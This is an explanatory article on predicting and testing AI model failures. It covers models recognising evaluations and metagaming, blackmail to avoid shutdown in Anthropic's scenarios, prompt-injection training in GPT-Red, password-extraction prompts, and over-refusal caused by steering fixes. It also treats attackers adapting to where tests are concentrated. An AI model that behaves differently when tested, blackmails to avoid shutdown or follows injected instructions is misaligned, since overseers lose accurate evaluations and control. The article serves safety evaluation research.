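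The choice of inputs may matter less for ranking whole models. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 to mark any misaligned responses. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents long scenarios to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two rankings of these eleven had a correlation of 0.97. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which of two explanations is right. Models that behave well in everyday chats may also behave well under pressure, or Petri's overall score may depend largely on everyday faults, such as making things up. If the second is right, the agreement would be little evidence about the rare and serious failures Petri was built to find.

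### Tests that models recognise

Models can often tell a test from real use and may behave better in a test. Replaying real conversations also helps with this problem. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They also had monitors read the model's reasoning for signs of metagaming, their term for a model thinking about how someone would grade or oversee it.

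| Source of the record | Classified as a test | Metagaming in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Alignment tests | 99.99–100% | 62–76% |
| Capability tests | 98.9–100% | 0.8–29% |

When asked, GPT-5.2 recognised 98.9% to 100% of the traditional test runs as tests, mostly from obvious signs such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". A model that recognises a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, or act on it if it does. But in one group of alignment tests for scheming, a monitor rated the influence of metagaming on the model's decisions at an average of 50.5 out of 100, compared with 0.08 in real conversations.

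A failure predictor trained on results from recognisable tests learns how the target fails when it can tell it is being tested. The predictor could then underestimate how often the target fails for ordinary users, even if the target never changes. This doesn't explain the poor performance of Challenging Prompts, since those prompts also come from real conversations.

Many tests for severe harm need invented scenarios, and simulation doesn't stop models from recognizing these as tests. According to the news outlet Transformer, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning referred to being in a test much more often than its predecessor's did, and Apollo Research, which tested the model independently, concluded that this limited the value of the test results.

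### Failures too rare for either method

OpenAI doesn't expect its simulation to measure anything that happens less often than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of containing it, but a billion conversations would contain about 100 such failures. A collection of past failures can't help if no one has ever noticed the failure.

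A model that refuses a request usually has some small chance of complying. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability, p, as the chance that it produces the harmful behaviour. If that behaviour is writing a particular sentence, testers can calculate p in one pass from the probabilities the model gives to the sentence's words, without the model having to write it. So even if the model refuses a thousand queries, testers can measure how close it came to failing on each one.

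The method uses the highest of these numbers to forecast how high they will go among many more queries. It first converts each probability to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises as p rises. It then takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line,

log(1/n) = aψ + b,

where one query in n scores at least ψ. Extending the line gives the score to expect for a larger n. The reason for expecting a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other record events. The highest values drawn from many different distributions come to follow one of a few standard patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution.

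Suppose testers try 1,000 queries. One in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the highest probability is 10⁻⁴. Going from one query in 100 to one in 1,000 is a tenfold increase in n, and the size of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4. If the trend follows a straight line, each further tenfold increase reduces the exponent by a third of its current size.

| One query in | Elicitation probability of at least | How testers know |
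|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ (0.0001%) | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ (0.01%) | Measured |
| 10,000 | 10⁻²·⁶⁷ (0.2%) | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹·⁷⁸ (1.7%) | Forecast |

Testers who saw only refusals would therefore expect the most effective of 100,000 queries to get the harmful sentence about once in 60 attempts. Even if each query had only a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one of the 100,000 succeeds would be 63%.

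Jones and colleagues tested this on four Claude models with requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological topics. Another model wrote 100,000 queries for each topic. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, some as small as 100 queries, 72% were that accurate.

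The other forecasts could be very far off. The average error over all sample sizes was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold. If 72% of the forecasts missed by less than one order of magnitude, the rest must have missed by more than three on average. Many of these errors don't matter in practice because both the forecast and the true probability were tiny, and the average difference between the two was less than 0.02. Underestimates are the dangerous errors, and they made up 34% of the total. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of only the highest ten, underestimated 72% of the time.

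Counting only one particular sentence as harmful is too narrow, since a model can give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword anywhere in the text. Their forecasts were again fairly accurate, and three times out of four they correctly predicted whether at least one query would succeed more than half the time. But this method needs at least 100 answers per query. Methods like that of Angell and colleagues, which estimate the chance of harm for one prompt from fewer samples, could reduce that number.

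### When the evaluation lacks a kind of input

The straight line describes only the kinds of query that testers tried. Suppose one query in 10,000 is of a rare kind, such as an unusual mixture of languages, and the model complies with these half the time. A test set of 1,000 queries has about a 90% chance of containing none of them, in which case the line in the example doesn't change and the forecast for 100,000 queries is still 1.7%. But 100,000 queries will contain about ten of them, so the true maximum is at least 50%. The forecast is then about 30 times too low, even though the test queries and the real ones came from the same source.

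Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, work out the mathematics of such errors. They divide the forecast's error into three main parts:

forecast − actual highest score ≈ sampling noise + effect of curvature − effect of missing kinds

Fitting a line to a handful of scores introduces sampling noise, which with ten scores makes the forecast slightly too high on average. Curvature can make the forecast too high or too low if the highest scores don't follow a straight line. Missing kinds of input can only make the forecast too low.

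They also tried the forecast on WildChat prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In the earlier study, 34% of forecasts were underestimates. The difference may come from the prompts. Jones and colleagues had a model write all the queries on a topic from the same instructions, while real users send a much more varied mixture, which can include more rare kinds of prompt.

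A better forecasting formula can't solve this, because the scores on common inputs may contain no information about the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the target model to make the forecast accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small test set and a large set that represents real use. They forecast the highest scores in the large set from the small one, then adjust the model to reduce the error. This could make the model more predictable by making it more dangerous, so their main method uses only the parts of each adjustment that would lower an input's risk. In one experiment without this safeguard, and without redrawing the split each time, the highest risk rose from 11% to over 50%.

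In the main language experiment, a small model had instructions never to reveal a password, and rare prompts contained text optimised to extract it. The training reduced the squared error of the forecast about 60-fold on new passwords, while ordinary safety training reduced it less than 6-fold. In a simulated maze with rare layouts full of traps, the training reduced the error 14-fold, about as much as training the agent to do better. On the toxic prompts, a version of the training that changes the model as little as possible reduced the error about 3-fold.

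The models had at most 8 billion parameters. A more basic limit is that the training sets and the new test sets contained the same rare kinds of input. The training can make a model's responses to those kinds easier to forecast from its responses to common inputs, but the experiments don't show that it would do the same for kinds left out of the training sets.

Testers can also search for rare behaviour in stages. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a prompt makes a model produce extremely long or repetitive output. They run random prompts, keep those with the most extreme responses, generate similar prompts and repeat. If a tenth of the prompts pass each of three stages, the probability that a random prompt would pass all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. As few as 200 runs were enough for an estimate,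 and the method works on commercial models because it needs only their responses. But the calculation requires an exact definition of a random prompt. Eshra and colleagues turn random numbers into strings of tokens, which are distributed quite differently from the messages people send. They therefore present their probabilities as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as estimates of how often users will see the behaviour.

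## What happens when developers fix the failures the predictor found

A predictor flags inputs that the model is likely to fail on, and testers run them. Developers usually train the model on the failures that testers find, which makes failures of that kind rarer. But the predictor learned from the old failures, so it still ranks inputs of that kind as the riskiest, and testers run them again in the next round. A good predictor can therefore go out of date faster than a poor one, because it leads developers to more of the failures it can recognise.

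### Three fixes with the same test result

Suppose a predictor flags a tenth of a model's inputs. The model fails on 10% of flagged inputs and 1% of unflagged ones. After the developers' fix, it fails on only 1% of flagged inputs. The table shows three things that may have happened to the unflagged inputs.

| | Failures, flagged | Failures, unflagged | Overall failure rate | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
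| Before the fix | 10% | 1% | 1.9% | 5.3 |
| The fix generalises | 1% | 0.1% | 0.19% | 5.3 |
| The fix stays local | 1% | 1% | 1.0% | 1.0 |
| The fix causes new failures elsewhere | 1% | 2% | 1.9% | 0.5 |

If the fix generalises, the predictor's ranking of inputs is still right, but its predicted probabilities are ten times too high. If the fix works only on the flagged inputs, the ranking is no better than chance. If it causes new failures elsewhere, the ranking is backwards and users encounter as many failures as before. Testers who rerun only the flagged inputs see the failure rate drop from 10% to 1% in all three cases.

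A fix can also work on only part of the flagged group. Suppose testers ran 100 of 1,000 flagged inputs, and training changed the model's behaviour only on those 100. The other 900 still fail as often as before, so the old ranking is still useful. But rerunning the same 100 would suggest that the problem is gone.

### Training on cases like the test

In 2025, Anthropic reported that AI models from several companies sometimes misbehaved in fictional scenarios built to tempt them, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to fix this. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across three such tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime). The researchers then generated tens of thousands of similar scenarios and trained the model on examples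 in which the assistant resisted the temptation.

| Training data | Amount, in tokens | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

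Training on examples of good behaviour alone had little effect, even though the examples closely resembled the tests. Adding the reasons for the behaviour nearly solved the problem on these tests. But training on scenarios similar to the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit, which covers a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues call this local fix risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

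The advice data worked better. In those conversations, a user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, so they look quite different from the tests. Training on them matched the best result with about a 28th of the data, and the resulting model also did best in the audit. Kutasov and colleagues think this is because the advice teaches the model why some actions are better than others. But broad data isn't enough by itself. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, misbehaviour on the tests was 19%.

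Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios like those in the blackmail test, almost never blackmailed anyone in that test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. This is weaker evidence than the experiments because the two models differ in many other ways. Kutasov and colleagues also consider direct training sensible for a narrow problem, such as a single trick for getting past a model's refusals.

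Even a fix that generalises may not last. In these experiments the improvement survived further reinforcement learning, but that training was aimed at making the model harmless. In a related project from August 2026, in which AI agents developed the fixes, Anthropic did not test whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. If a fix wears off, the old ranking becomes useful again, so testers have a reason to keep old predictors.

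### Twenty rounds of finding and fixing

Developers find and fix failures over many rounds, so the effect of a single round may be misleading. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) ran 20 rounds with a model that reads a paragraph and decides whether a given sentence follows from it. Crowd workers wrote sentences about ten paragraphs and earned a bonus for each one that fooled the model but not other people. After each round of 550 sentences, the researchers trained the model on everything collected so far, and the workers then tried to fool the new version. A second group tried to fool the original model in every round, and a third wrote sentences without seeing any model.

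As the model improved, workers fooled it less often. To check whether it had only learned their favourite tricks, the researchers and five outside experts wrote about 1,000 test sentences without using a model. After 20 rounds, the model got 84.4% of them right. It made 26% fewer errors than a model trained on the third group's sentences, which implies that the other model got about 79% right. A model trained on sentences that workers had aimed at the original model scored in between. Collecting failures of the latest version therefore worked better than continuing to collect those of an old one.

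The advantage appeared only after the first four rounds. Until then, ordinary sentences gave the best results, possibly because a small set of hard and varied examples is difficult to learn from. Each sentence written to fool the model also cost about twice as much as an ordinary one.

The fix generalised to new sentences about the same ten paragraphs, but not to other texts. On two outside datasets, the final models did about as well as the model had done before the first round. A developer who tested only on the ten paragraphs would mistake the fix for a general one.

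Wallace and colleagues relied on people, who can notice that a trick has stopped working and try another, which a predictor trained once can't do. In *GPT-Red*, a much larger project at OpenAI, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) used a language model to do the searching. They trained it to plant malicious instructions in the material other models read, and at the same time trained those models to ignore the instructions. The searching model's success rate dipped whenever the others learned to resist its current strategy, and the model then found a new one. A predictor trained on failures from before such a dip would give its highest scores to a strategy that no longer worked.

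Those fixes generalised to some extent. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of the planted instructions and held out the stronger half, several datasets, and all of agentic coding. By the end of training, the model resisted more than half of the attacks in each held-out group, and 89% in the best one. Training against a searching model that kept learning also produced more robust models than training against a fixed one.

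### New failures next to the repair

In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) looked at whether repairing a failure has side effects on similar requests. They collected 400 harmful requests that eight open models had answered, 50 per model. For each request, they generated 19 variants with the same harmful intent, such as rewordings and translations, and ten harmless neighbours. Five of the neighbours kept the structure of the request but asked for something innocent, and five used its alarming words in an innocent question.

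They then tried four methods that push a model towards refusing by changing its activations as it runs, without retraining it. The table shows four of the 16 combinations of method and model that they report in most detail. The check for wider damage is MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge.

| Method and model | Harmful request and variants refused | Harmless neighbours answered | MMLU accuracy |
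|---|---|---|---|
| CAST, Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2% → 81.5% | 97.1% → 70.8% | 68.3% → 68.2% |
| CAST, Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% → 58.5% | 98.8% → 76.8% | 58.4% → 57.9% |
| AST, Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% → 87.1% | 98.8% → 28.4% | 58.4% → 41.2% |
| AlphaSteer, Mistral 7B | 32.2% → 73.2% | 99.2% → 95.8% | 62.0% → 51.7% |

CAST barely lowers Llama's MMLU score, but the model now refuses more than a quarter of the harmless neighbours. On Mistral, AlphaSteer does little damage near the repair but lowers general knowledge by ten points. A developer who ran only one of these checks would miss one of the two problems. Ordinary retraining may have different side effects, since these methods act directly on refusal.

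The wrongly refused questions also create a problem for the predictor, because testers who count only harmful answers as failures will record each of these refusals as a success. A predictor that reads the text may well flag these harmless questions, since they share words with the harmful requests, but testers could run them and still not notice that the fix had made the model wrongly refuse them.

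Some patches carry over well to new prompts. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) trained a patch of 50 artificial tokens that developers place before every prompt to make a model's output less toxic. The patch also worked on prompts from a dataset it had not been trained on, though both datasets are used to test for similar kinds of output.

A new version can move the weak points further. According to *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), Fable 5 was much more robust than Opus 4.8, but Fable 5.1 lost most of that gain, and each of the three models was weakest against a different kind of harmful request.

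### Why repaired files fail again

In software, a good place to look for the next bug is where developers have just fixed one. Kim, Zimmermann and colleagues (2007), in *Predicting Faults from Cached History*, used this principle to build a predictor that keeps a list of a tenth of a project's files. When developers fix a bug in a file that isn't on the list, the predictor adds that file and others that developers often change along with it. To make room, it drops files such as those that have gone longest without a bug. In seven open-source projects, the listed files contained 73% to 95% of the bugs that developers fixed next.

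These figures somewhat overstate how well the predictor performs, because Kim and colleagues chose the best settings for each project after seeing the results. A tenth of the files can also contain much more than a tenth of the code, since the predictor starts with the largest files. But most of the successful predictions came from recent bugs. In one project, where the predictor listed functions rather than files, 59% of the successful predictions came from an earlier bug in the same function, and only 18% came from the initial choice of large functions.

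Kim and colleagues suggest that programmers who misunderstand a piece of code make several mistakes in it at once, so fixing one leaves the others. The fix can also go wrong, and they cite earlier work in which fixes were riskier than other changes. Language models that repair code may have the same problem. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026) studied repeated repairs to the files that configure cloud systems, and found that large rewrites often came with new security problems and that later repairs achieved less than earlier ones.

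A software predictor can raise its estimate of risk after a fix, while a predictor for an AI model may have to lower it. Whether to raise or lower the estimate for an AI model depends on how much of the weakness the fix covers. If training has fixed the failures only on the exact prompts that testers found, rewordings of those prompts are still risky, just like the remaining bugs in a file. If it has fixed the whole group of similar prompts, testers should look elsewhere. Testers can tell which has happened by running new inputs of the same kind that the developers haven't trained on.

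### Learning only from flagged inputs

Training a new predictor on results from the repaired model would only partly correct an outdated ranking. Testers know the outcome only for inputs they have run, and under prioritized testing those are the flagged ones, a problem statisticians call selective labelling. In the example where the fix causes new failures elsewhere, all the new results would come from the flagged tenth, no matter how many tests they ran this way. The new predictor could learn which flagged inputs are still risky, but for the other nine-tenths it would have only old results, which show a failure rate of 1% although the true rate is now 2%.

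*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses the same problem in software used to decide where police patrol. Officers mostly discover crimes where they patrol, and the software uses those discoveries to choose where to send them next. The paper represents this with an urn of coloured balls, one colour per neighbourhood. The urn can also represent testing an AI model on two types of question, A and B, if each type has its own colour and each ball stands for a recorded failure. Testers draw a ball, put it back and run a question of the type that matches its colour. If the model fails, they add another ball of that colour.

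Suppose both types fail equally often and the urn starts with one ball of each. Tests without a failure leave the urn unchanged, so only the failures matter. If the first three all happen to be of type A, the urn changes like this:

| Failures found so far | Balls for A | Balls for B | Chance that the next test is of type A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 75% |
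| 3 | 4 | 1 | 80% |

The chance of such a run is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, or one in four, compared with one in eight if testers chose the type by tossing a coin. The share of tests that go to A eventually settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%. So there is a one in five chance that one type ends up with less than a tenth of the tests, even though both are equally risky. If the urn starts with 60 balls for A and 40 for B, the share will probably stay within a few points of 60%, however many tests follow.

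Unequal failure rates make the outcome more extreme. Ensign and colleagues prove that if A fails 10% of the time and B 11%, the urn will eventually send practically all tests to B. The table shows the expected numbers for a simplified version, where testers run 1,000 tests per round and divide them between A and B in proportion to the failures each had in the previous round.

| Round | Tests on A | Tests on B | Failures on A | Failures on B |
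|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 48 | 58 |
| 3 | 452 | 548 | 45 | 60 |
| 10 | 298 | 702 | 30 | 77 |
| 25 | 92 | 908 | 9 | 100 |

B gets more tests because it had more failures, and its failure count then grows partly because of the extra tests. This does little harm to the search for failures, since B is slightly riskier. But testers find only about 109 failures per round instead of 105, and they have almost stopped looking at questions that fail nearly as often.

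The failure rates in the urn model never change, but developers fix the failures that testers find, which can partly undo the feedback. Suppose the records contain 900 failures for B and 100 for A, and a fix reduces B's failure rate to 1% while A's stays at 10%. The next 1,000 tests, with 900 on B and 100 on A, find about nine failures in B and ten in A. Testers will give A 53% of the next round if they use only these new results, but only 11% if they add them to the old records. Discarding records from before the fix therefore helps a lot, but only if A was still getting some tests.

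### Correcting the records

The correction that Ensign and colleagues propose is to discard some of the discoveries, and more of them from places that get more visits. In the urn, testers who find a failure draw a second ball, and add a new one only if the second ball's colour differs from the first. If a share s of the balls is for A, and f_A and f_B are the failure rates, then

P(add a ball for A) = s · f_A · (1 − s)

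P(add a ball for B) = (1 − s) · f_B · s.

Both rates contain the factor s(1 − s), which cancels, so new balls arrive in the ratio f_A to f_B, whatever the urn contains. Suppose testers run 900 questions of type A and 100 of type B, and the model fails 10% of each. They find 90 failures in A and ten in B. They keep a tenth of the failures in A and nine-tenths of those in B, which leaves nine of each.

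This throws away 82 of the 100 failures. Testers can instead keep them all and divide the count for each type by the share of tests that type received, which gives 90/0.9 = 100 and 10/0.1 = 100. Ensign and colleagues point out that this is a standard method from survey research, and it uses the same logic as importance sampling. Testers can use it only if they recorded how likely each input was to be chosen.

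Ensign and colleagues tested the correction with data on drug crime in Oakland, California. Based on estimated drug use, 56.7% of patrols should have gone to the busier of two neighbourhoods. The uncorrected urn eventually sent all of them there, while the corrected one settled near the right share. They also corrected the records they fed to PredPol, a commercial policing program. Its predictions then fell around the right share but were still noisy.

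User reports help less than one might expect. Suppose A fails 5% of the time and B 20%, so A should get 20% of the tests. If testers give user reports and their own findings equal weight, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives A only 13%. This assumes that users report failures in A and B equally reliably, but some failures are much harder for them to notice.

As with importance sampling, no correction works for inputs that testers never run. If testers use a strict cut-off, they never run any unflagged inputs unless they also pick some at random.

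## What happens when attackers adapt to where tests are concentrated

Gaps in testing matter more when someone is looking for them. Suppose the railway's assistant wrongly promises a refund on one question in 10,000. Ordinary customers ask such a question only by accident, so their average failure rate is 0.01%. A fraudster who discovers one can ask it every day and get a failure rate close to 100%.

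Attackers choose inputs because the model fails on them, and failures are most likely to survive where nobody has tested. The mix of inputs therefore depends on what testers chose to test. In ordinary drift, the mix changes for reasons unrelated to testing, such as a storm that makes customers ask about refunds. A model that does well on average may still be easy to attack, because an attacker's success depends on the worst input they can find.

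### Spam filters and spammers

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues pointed out in *Adversarial Classification* (2004) that the usual methods for concept drift don't solve this problem, because they allow the data to change over time but not in response to the classifier. They therefore treated spam filtering as a game. The filter gains points for sorting mail correctly and loses points for mistakes. The spammer gains 20 points for each spam message that gets through but loses points for every change to its wording, and gives up on a message if disguising it would lose more points than getting it through would gain.

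The filter used naive Bayes, which adds up the evidence from each word. It caught 80% of the spam in one collection, missing 94 of 481 messages. That result did not indicate that the filter would miss all 481 once the spammer could add words at a penalty of one point per word.

Dalvi and colleagues then gave the filter a reply. For each message x′ that arrives, the new filter works out which spam messages the spammer would have turned into x′, and adds up their probabilities:

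P(x′ arrives | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over all messages x that the spammer would send as x′.

This filter missed only 93. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the old filter missed 408 and the new one 164.

Real filters are unlikely to recover so well, because the new filter was built with exact knowledge of the spammer's costs and methods, and the spammer didn't know the filter had changed. When the two sides kept responding to each other, the filter's score kept swinging between two values. Words the spammer had added became common in spam, so the filter stopped treating them as signs of honest mail. The spammer then dropped them, and they became signs of honest mail again. Testers who stop checking for an old weakness may see it return in the same way.

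### An inspection game

Testers face a similar opponent when they decide which inputs to check. Suppose there are two regions, A and B, each containing one kind of request. In each round, the testers can cover one region and an attacker picks one to attack. If they pick the same region, the testers catch the failure and it does no harm. An undetected failure does 10 units of harm in A and 4 in B.

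A failure predictor that accounts for harm ranks A first. If the testers always cover A, the attacker chooses B and the testers lose 4 every round. If they instead cover A with probability q and B otherwise, their expected loss is 10(1 − q) when the attacker chooses A and 4q when the attacker chooses B. These are equal at q = 5/7, where the expected loss is 20/7, or about 2.86, whichever the attacker chooses.

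| How the testers choose | Loss if the attacker picks A | Loss if the attacker picks B | Loss against the attacker's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Always B | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Toss a coin | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| A with probability 5/7 | 2.86 | 2.86 | 2.86 |

The attacker exploits the fixed order of testing, but randomness alone doesn't help, because the coin toss does worse than always covering A. To set the right odds, the testers need the estimates of 10 and 4. Each estimate combines the harm from a failure with the chance that an attack succeeds, and a failure predictor can supply that chance.

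With more regions, the same reasoning can leave some of them untested. If an attack on a third region would cause a loss of only 2, the attacker does better in A or B, so the testers can ignore the third region. A strict cut-off is therefore sometimes correct, but only if the estimated loss of 2 is accurate.

Suppose an update swaps the two losses and the testers don't notice. The attacker now goes to B, and the testers lose 10 × 5/7, or about 7.1 a round. Randomising still limits the damage from their outdated predictor, because they would lose 10 by always covering A, but their current odds are worse than a coin toss, which would lose them 5.

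The record of past attacks can also mislead testers. By the same calculation, the attacker's best strategy is to attack B five times out of seven. A predictor trained on how often each region was attacked would rank B first, and testers who followed it would leave A open to attack.

### Randomised patrols

Police at Los Angeles International Airport (LAX) have used this kind of game since August 2007 to schedule road checkpoints and dog patrols. *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010) describes the software, ARMOR, and a related program that the US air marshals began to try out in 2009. The police enter values for a successful and a failed attack on each target. ARMOR assumes that the attacker watches long enough to learn how likely each target is to be guarded, then picks the best one to attack. It calculates the probabilities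 that leave the police best off against such an attacker.

Before ARMOR, officers rotated the checkpoints with some random changes, but never put one on the same road two days in a row. An attacker who noticed this would know that yesterday's road had no checkpoint today. Jain and colleagues simulated attackers who looked for such patterns, and the old kind of schedule did worse than ARMOR's. In another simulation, three dog units assigned with weighted odds protected the terminals better than six assigned with equal odds (an average score of 1.11 against −1.47). These simulations assume that attackers reason as the game predicts, so they can't show whether real ones do.

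Evidence from the airport is limited. Checkpoints found 30 drug offences in 2008, compared with 4 in the 15 months before ARMOR. But the number of checkpoints varied, and drivers carrying drugs may never have studied the checkpoints. A controlled trial would have to alternate between the old and new schedules for months, and switching between them could change what attackers do.

Poachers provide better evidence that real opponents respond to coverage. Xu, Perrault and colleagues (2020), in *Game Theory on the Ground*, analysed seven years of ranger patrols in two Ugandan national parks, divided into squares of one kilometre. They estimated the chance of finding snares or other signs of poaching from

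log-odds = attractiveness of the square + β · current patrol effort + γ · past patrol effort.

The formula has to include current effort because rangers who search harder find more. γ was negative in all eight versions of the analysis. A one-standard-deviation increase in past patrolling lowered the odds of finding poaching in the next period by 4% to 26%.

Rangers were also more likely to find poaching in a square if they had recently found it in neighbouring squares. Xu and colleagues conclude that patrols push poachers into nearby squares. But poachers who work in one area for a while would produce the same pattern, so the evidence that patrols deter poachers is stronger than the evidence about where those poachers go.

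Some rangers already use PAWS, which predicts poaching in each square and passes the predictions to a patrol planner based on game theory (*AI for Social Impact*, 2020). According to *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (2019), allowing for uncertainty in the predictions increased snare detection by 30% on average.

### How fast malware detectors decay

Malware researchers have years of dated examples from people trying to evade classifiers. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. They trained two published detectors on the 2014 apps and tested them on apps from each later month. DREBIN classifies apps by features such as their permissions, and MaMaDroid by how their functions call one another.

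Two later studies cover a much longer period. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) includes just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025 and also reports tests on an older dataset, API Graph. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) includes 858,859 apps from the same years. Both collections omit 2015 for lack of data. The results in the last three rows of the table are all for the same type of detector, which combines many decision trees.

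| Detector or dataset | Training years | F1 without a long gap | F1 on later apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 2014 | 0.91 | 0.58 (2015–16) |
| MaMaDroid | 2014 | 0.83 | 0.32 (2015–16) |
| LAMDA | 2013–14 | 0.97 | 0.59 (2016–17), 0.47 (2018–25) |
| McNdroid | 2013 | 0.92 | 0.40 (2016–17), 0.36 (2018–25) |
| API Graph | 2012 | 0.86 | 0.67 (2014), 0.68 (2015–18) |

The first two rows overstate the effect of age because their starting figures come from random cross-validation over all three years. Pendlebury and colleagues also retrained the detectors every month on all the apps so far, which gives a fairer comparison. With retraining, DREBIN averaged 0.82 and MaMaDroid 0.68. So age accounts for about 24 of the 33 points DREBIN lost within two years and 36 of the 51 MaMaDroid lost.

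As with buggy code, F1 also falls when malware becomes rarer. LAMDA contains relatively little malware from 2017 and from 2023 onwards, and its sharpest drops in F1 came between 2016 and 2017 and between 2023 and 2024. The share of malware the detector missed doesn't depend on how common malware is. It rose from 1.7% to 50.5% in 2016–17 and 64.1% in 2018–25, while the share of harmless apps it flagged fell from 2.7% to 1.3%. A user would have seen fewer false alarms and might have thought the detector was improving.

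The size of the decay depends heavily on the data. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the TESSERACT*, tested five detectors on two datasets that covered the same years and followed Pendlebury and colleagues' rules. All five did better on one of the datasets, API Graph. Its creators counted an app as malware only if at least 15 antivirus programs flagged it, while the other dataset required four, so API Graph may contain malware that is easier to recognise. New families of malware also steadily replaced old ones in the other dataset, but not in API Graph.

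*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) trained a Windows malware detector on the first three months of a 14-month dataset. The detector's ability to rank malware above harmless programs barely declined, and its AUROC never fell below 0.9986. But the cut-off meant to flag 0.1% of harmless programs flagged 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. Families absent from the training data grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's malware, and the detector caught 70% to 96% of that malware, compared with 97% to 99% of malware from familiar families. The overall AUROC obscured this weaker detection because most of the malware still came from familiar families.

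### How much of the decay is adaptation

Malware also changes for reasons unrelated to detectors. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) lists two such reasons alongside attempts to avoid detection: malware writers fix bugs and add functions, and the compilers and libraries they use change. *TIF* (2025) leaves out attacks designed with knowledge of the detector and finds that the remaining changes still weaken detectors.

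Kamol and colleagues found that harmless apps had changed more since 2013 than malware had, especially in how their functions call one another. Haque and colleagues had guessed the opposite because the rate of false alarms was low. But harmless apps can change a great deal and still cause few false alarms if they don't come to resemble old malware.

Attackers probably cause some of the decay deliberately. *Trident* (2026) cites research showing that malware developers often run early versions through public detection tools and revise them before release. *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions* (2024) uses the term "adversarial concept drift" when future inputs depend on the current classifier, as they do here. None of the long-term studies separates deliberate adaptation from other causes of decay, so the declines in the table don't measure the effect of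 adaptation alone.

*REPLICANT* (2026) reports that keeping up with drift and resisting deliberate evasion are largely separate abilities, and that no earlier method it tested improved both over three years. Refitting a predictor to recent failures may therefore not protect it against someone trying to get around it.

### What the attacker knows and can afford

In the inspection game, the testers can safely let the attacker learn the odds, because the average loss is 2.86 whichever region the attacker chooses. But they have to keep each round's choice secret. An attacker who knew it would always attack the uncovered region, and the average loss would be 5/7 × 4 + 2/7 × 10, or about 5.7, which is worse than the 4 the testers would lose by always covering A.

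The patrol example carries over only partly to AI models, because a terrorist who picks the wrong terminal gets caught, while someone who picks the wrong kind of request may be able to try another. If testers check a model once before release and failed attempts have no consequences, attackers can find out which region the testers left out. Randomising helps more when testers choose again where to test between attempts, as in continuous monitoring, or when a failed attempt has consequences, such as the loss of an account.

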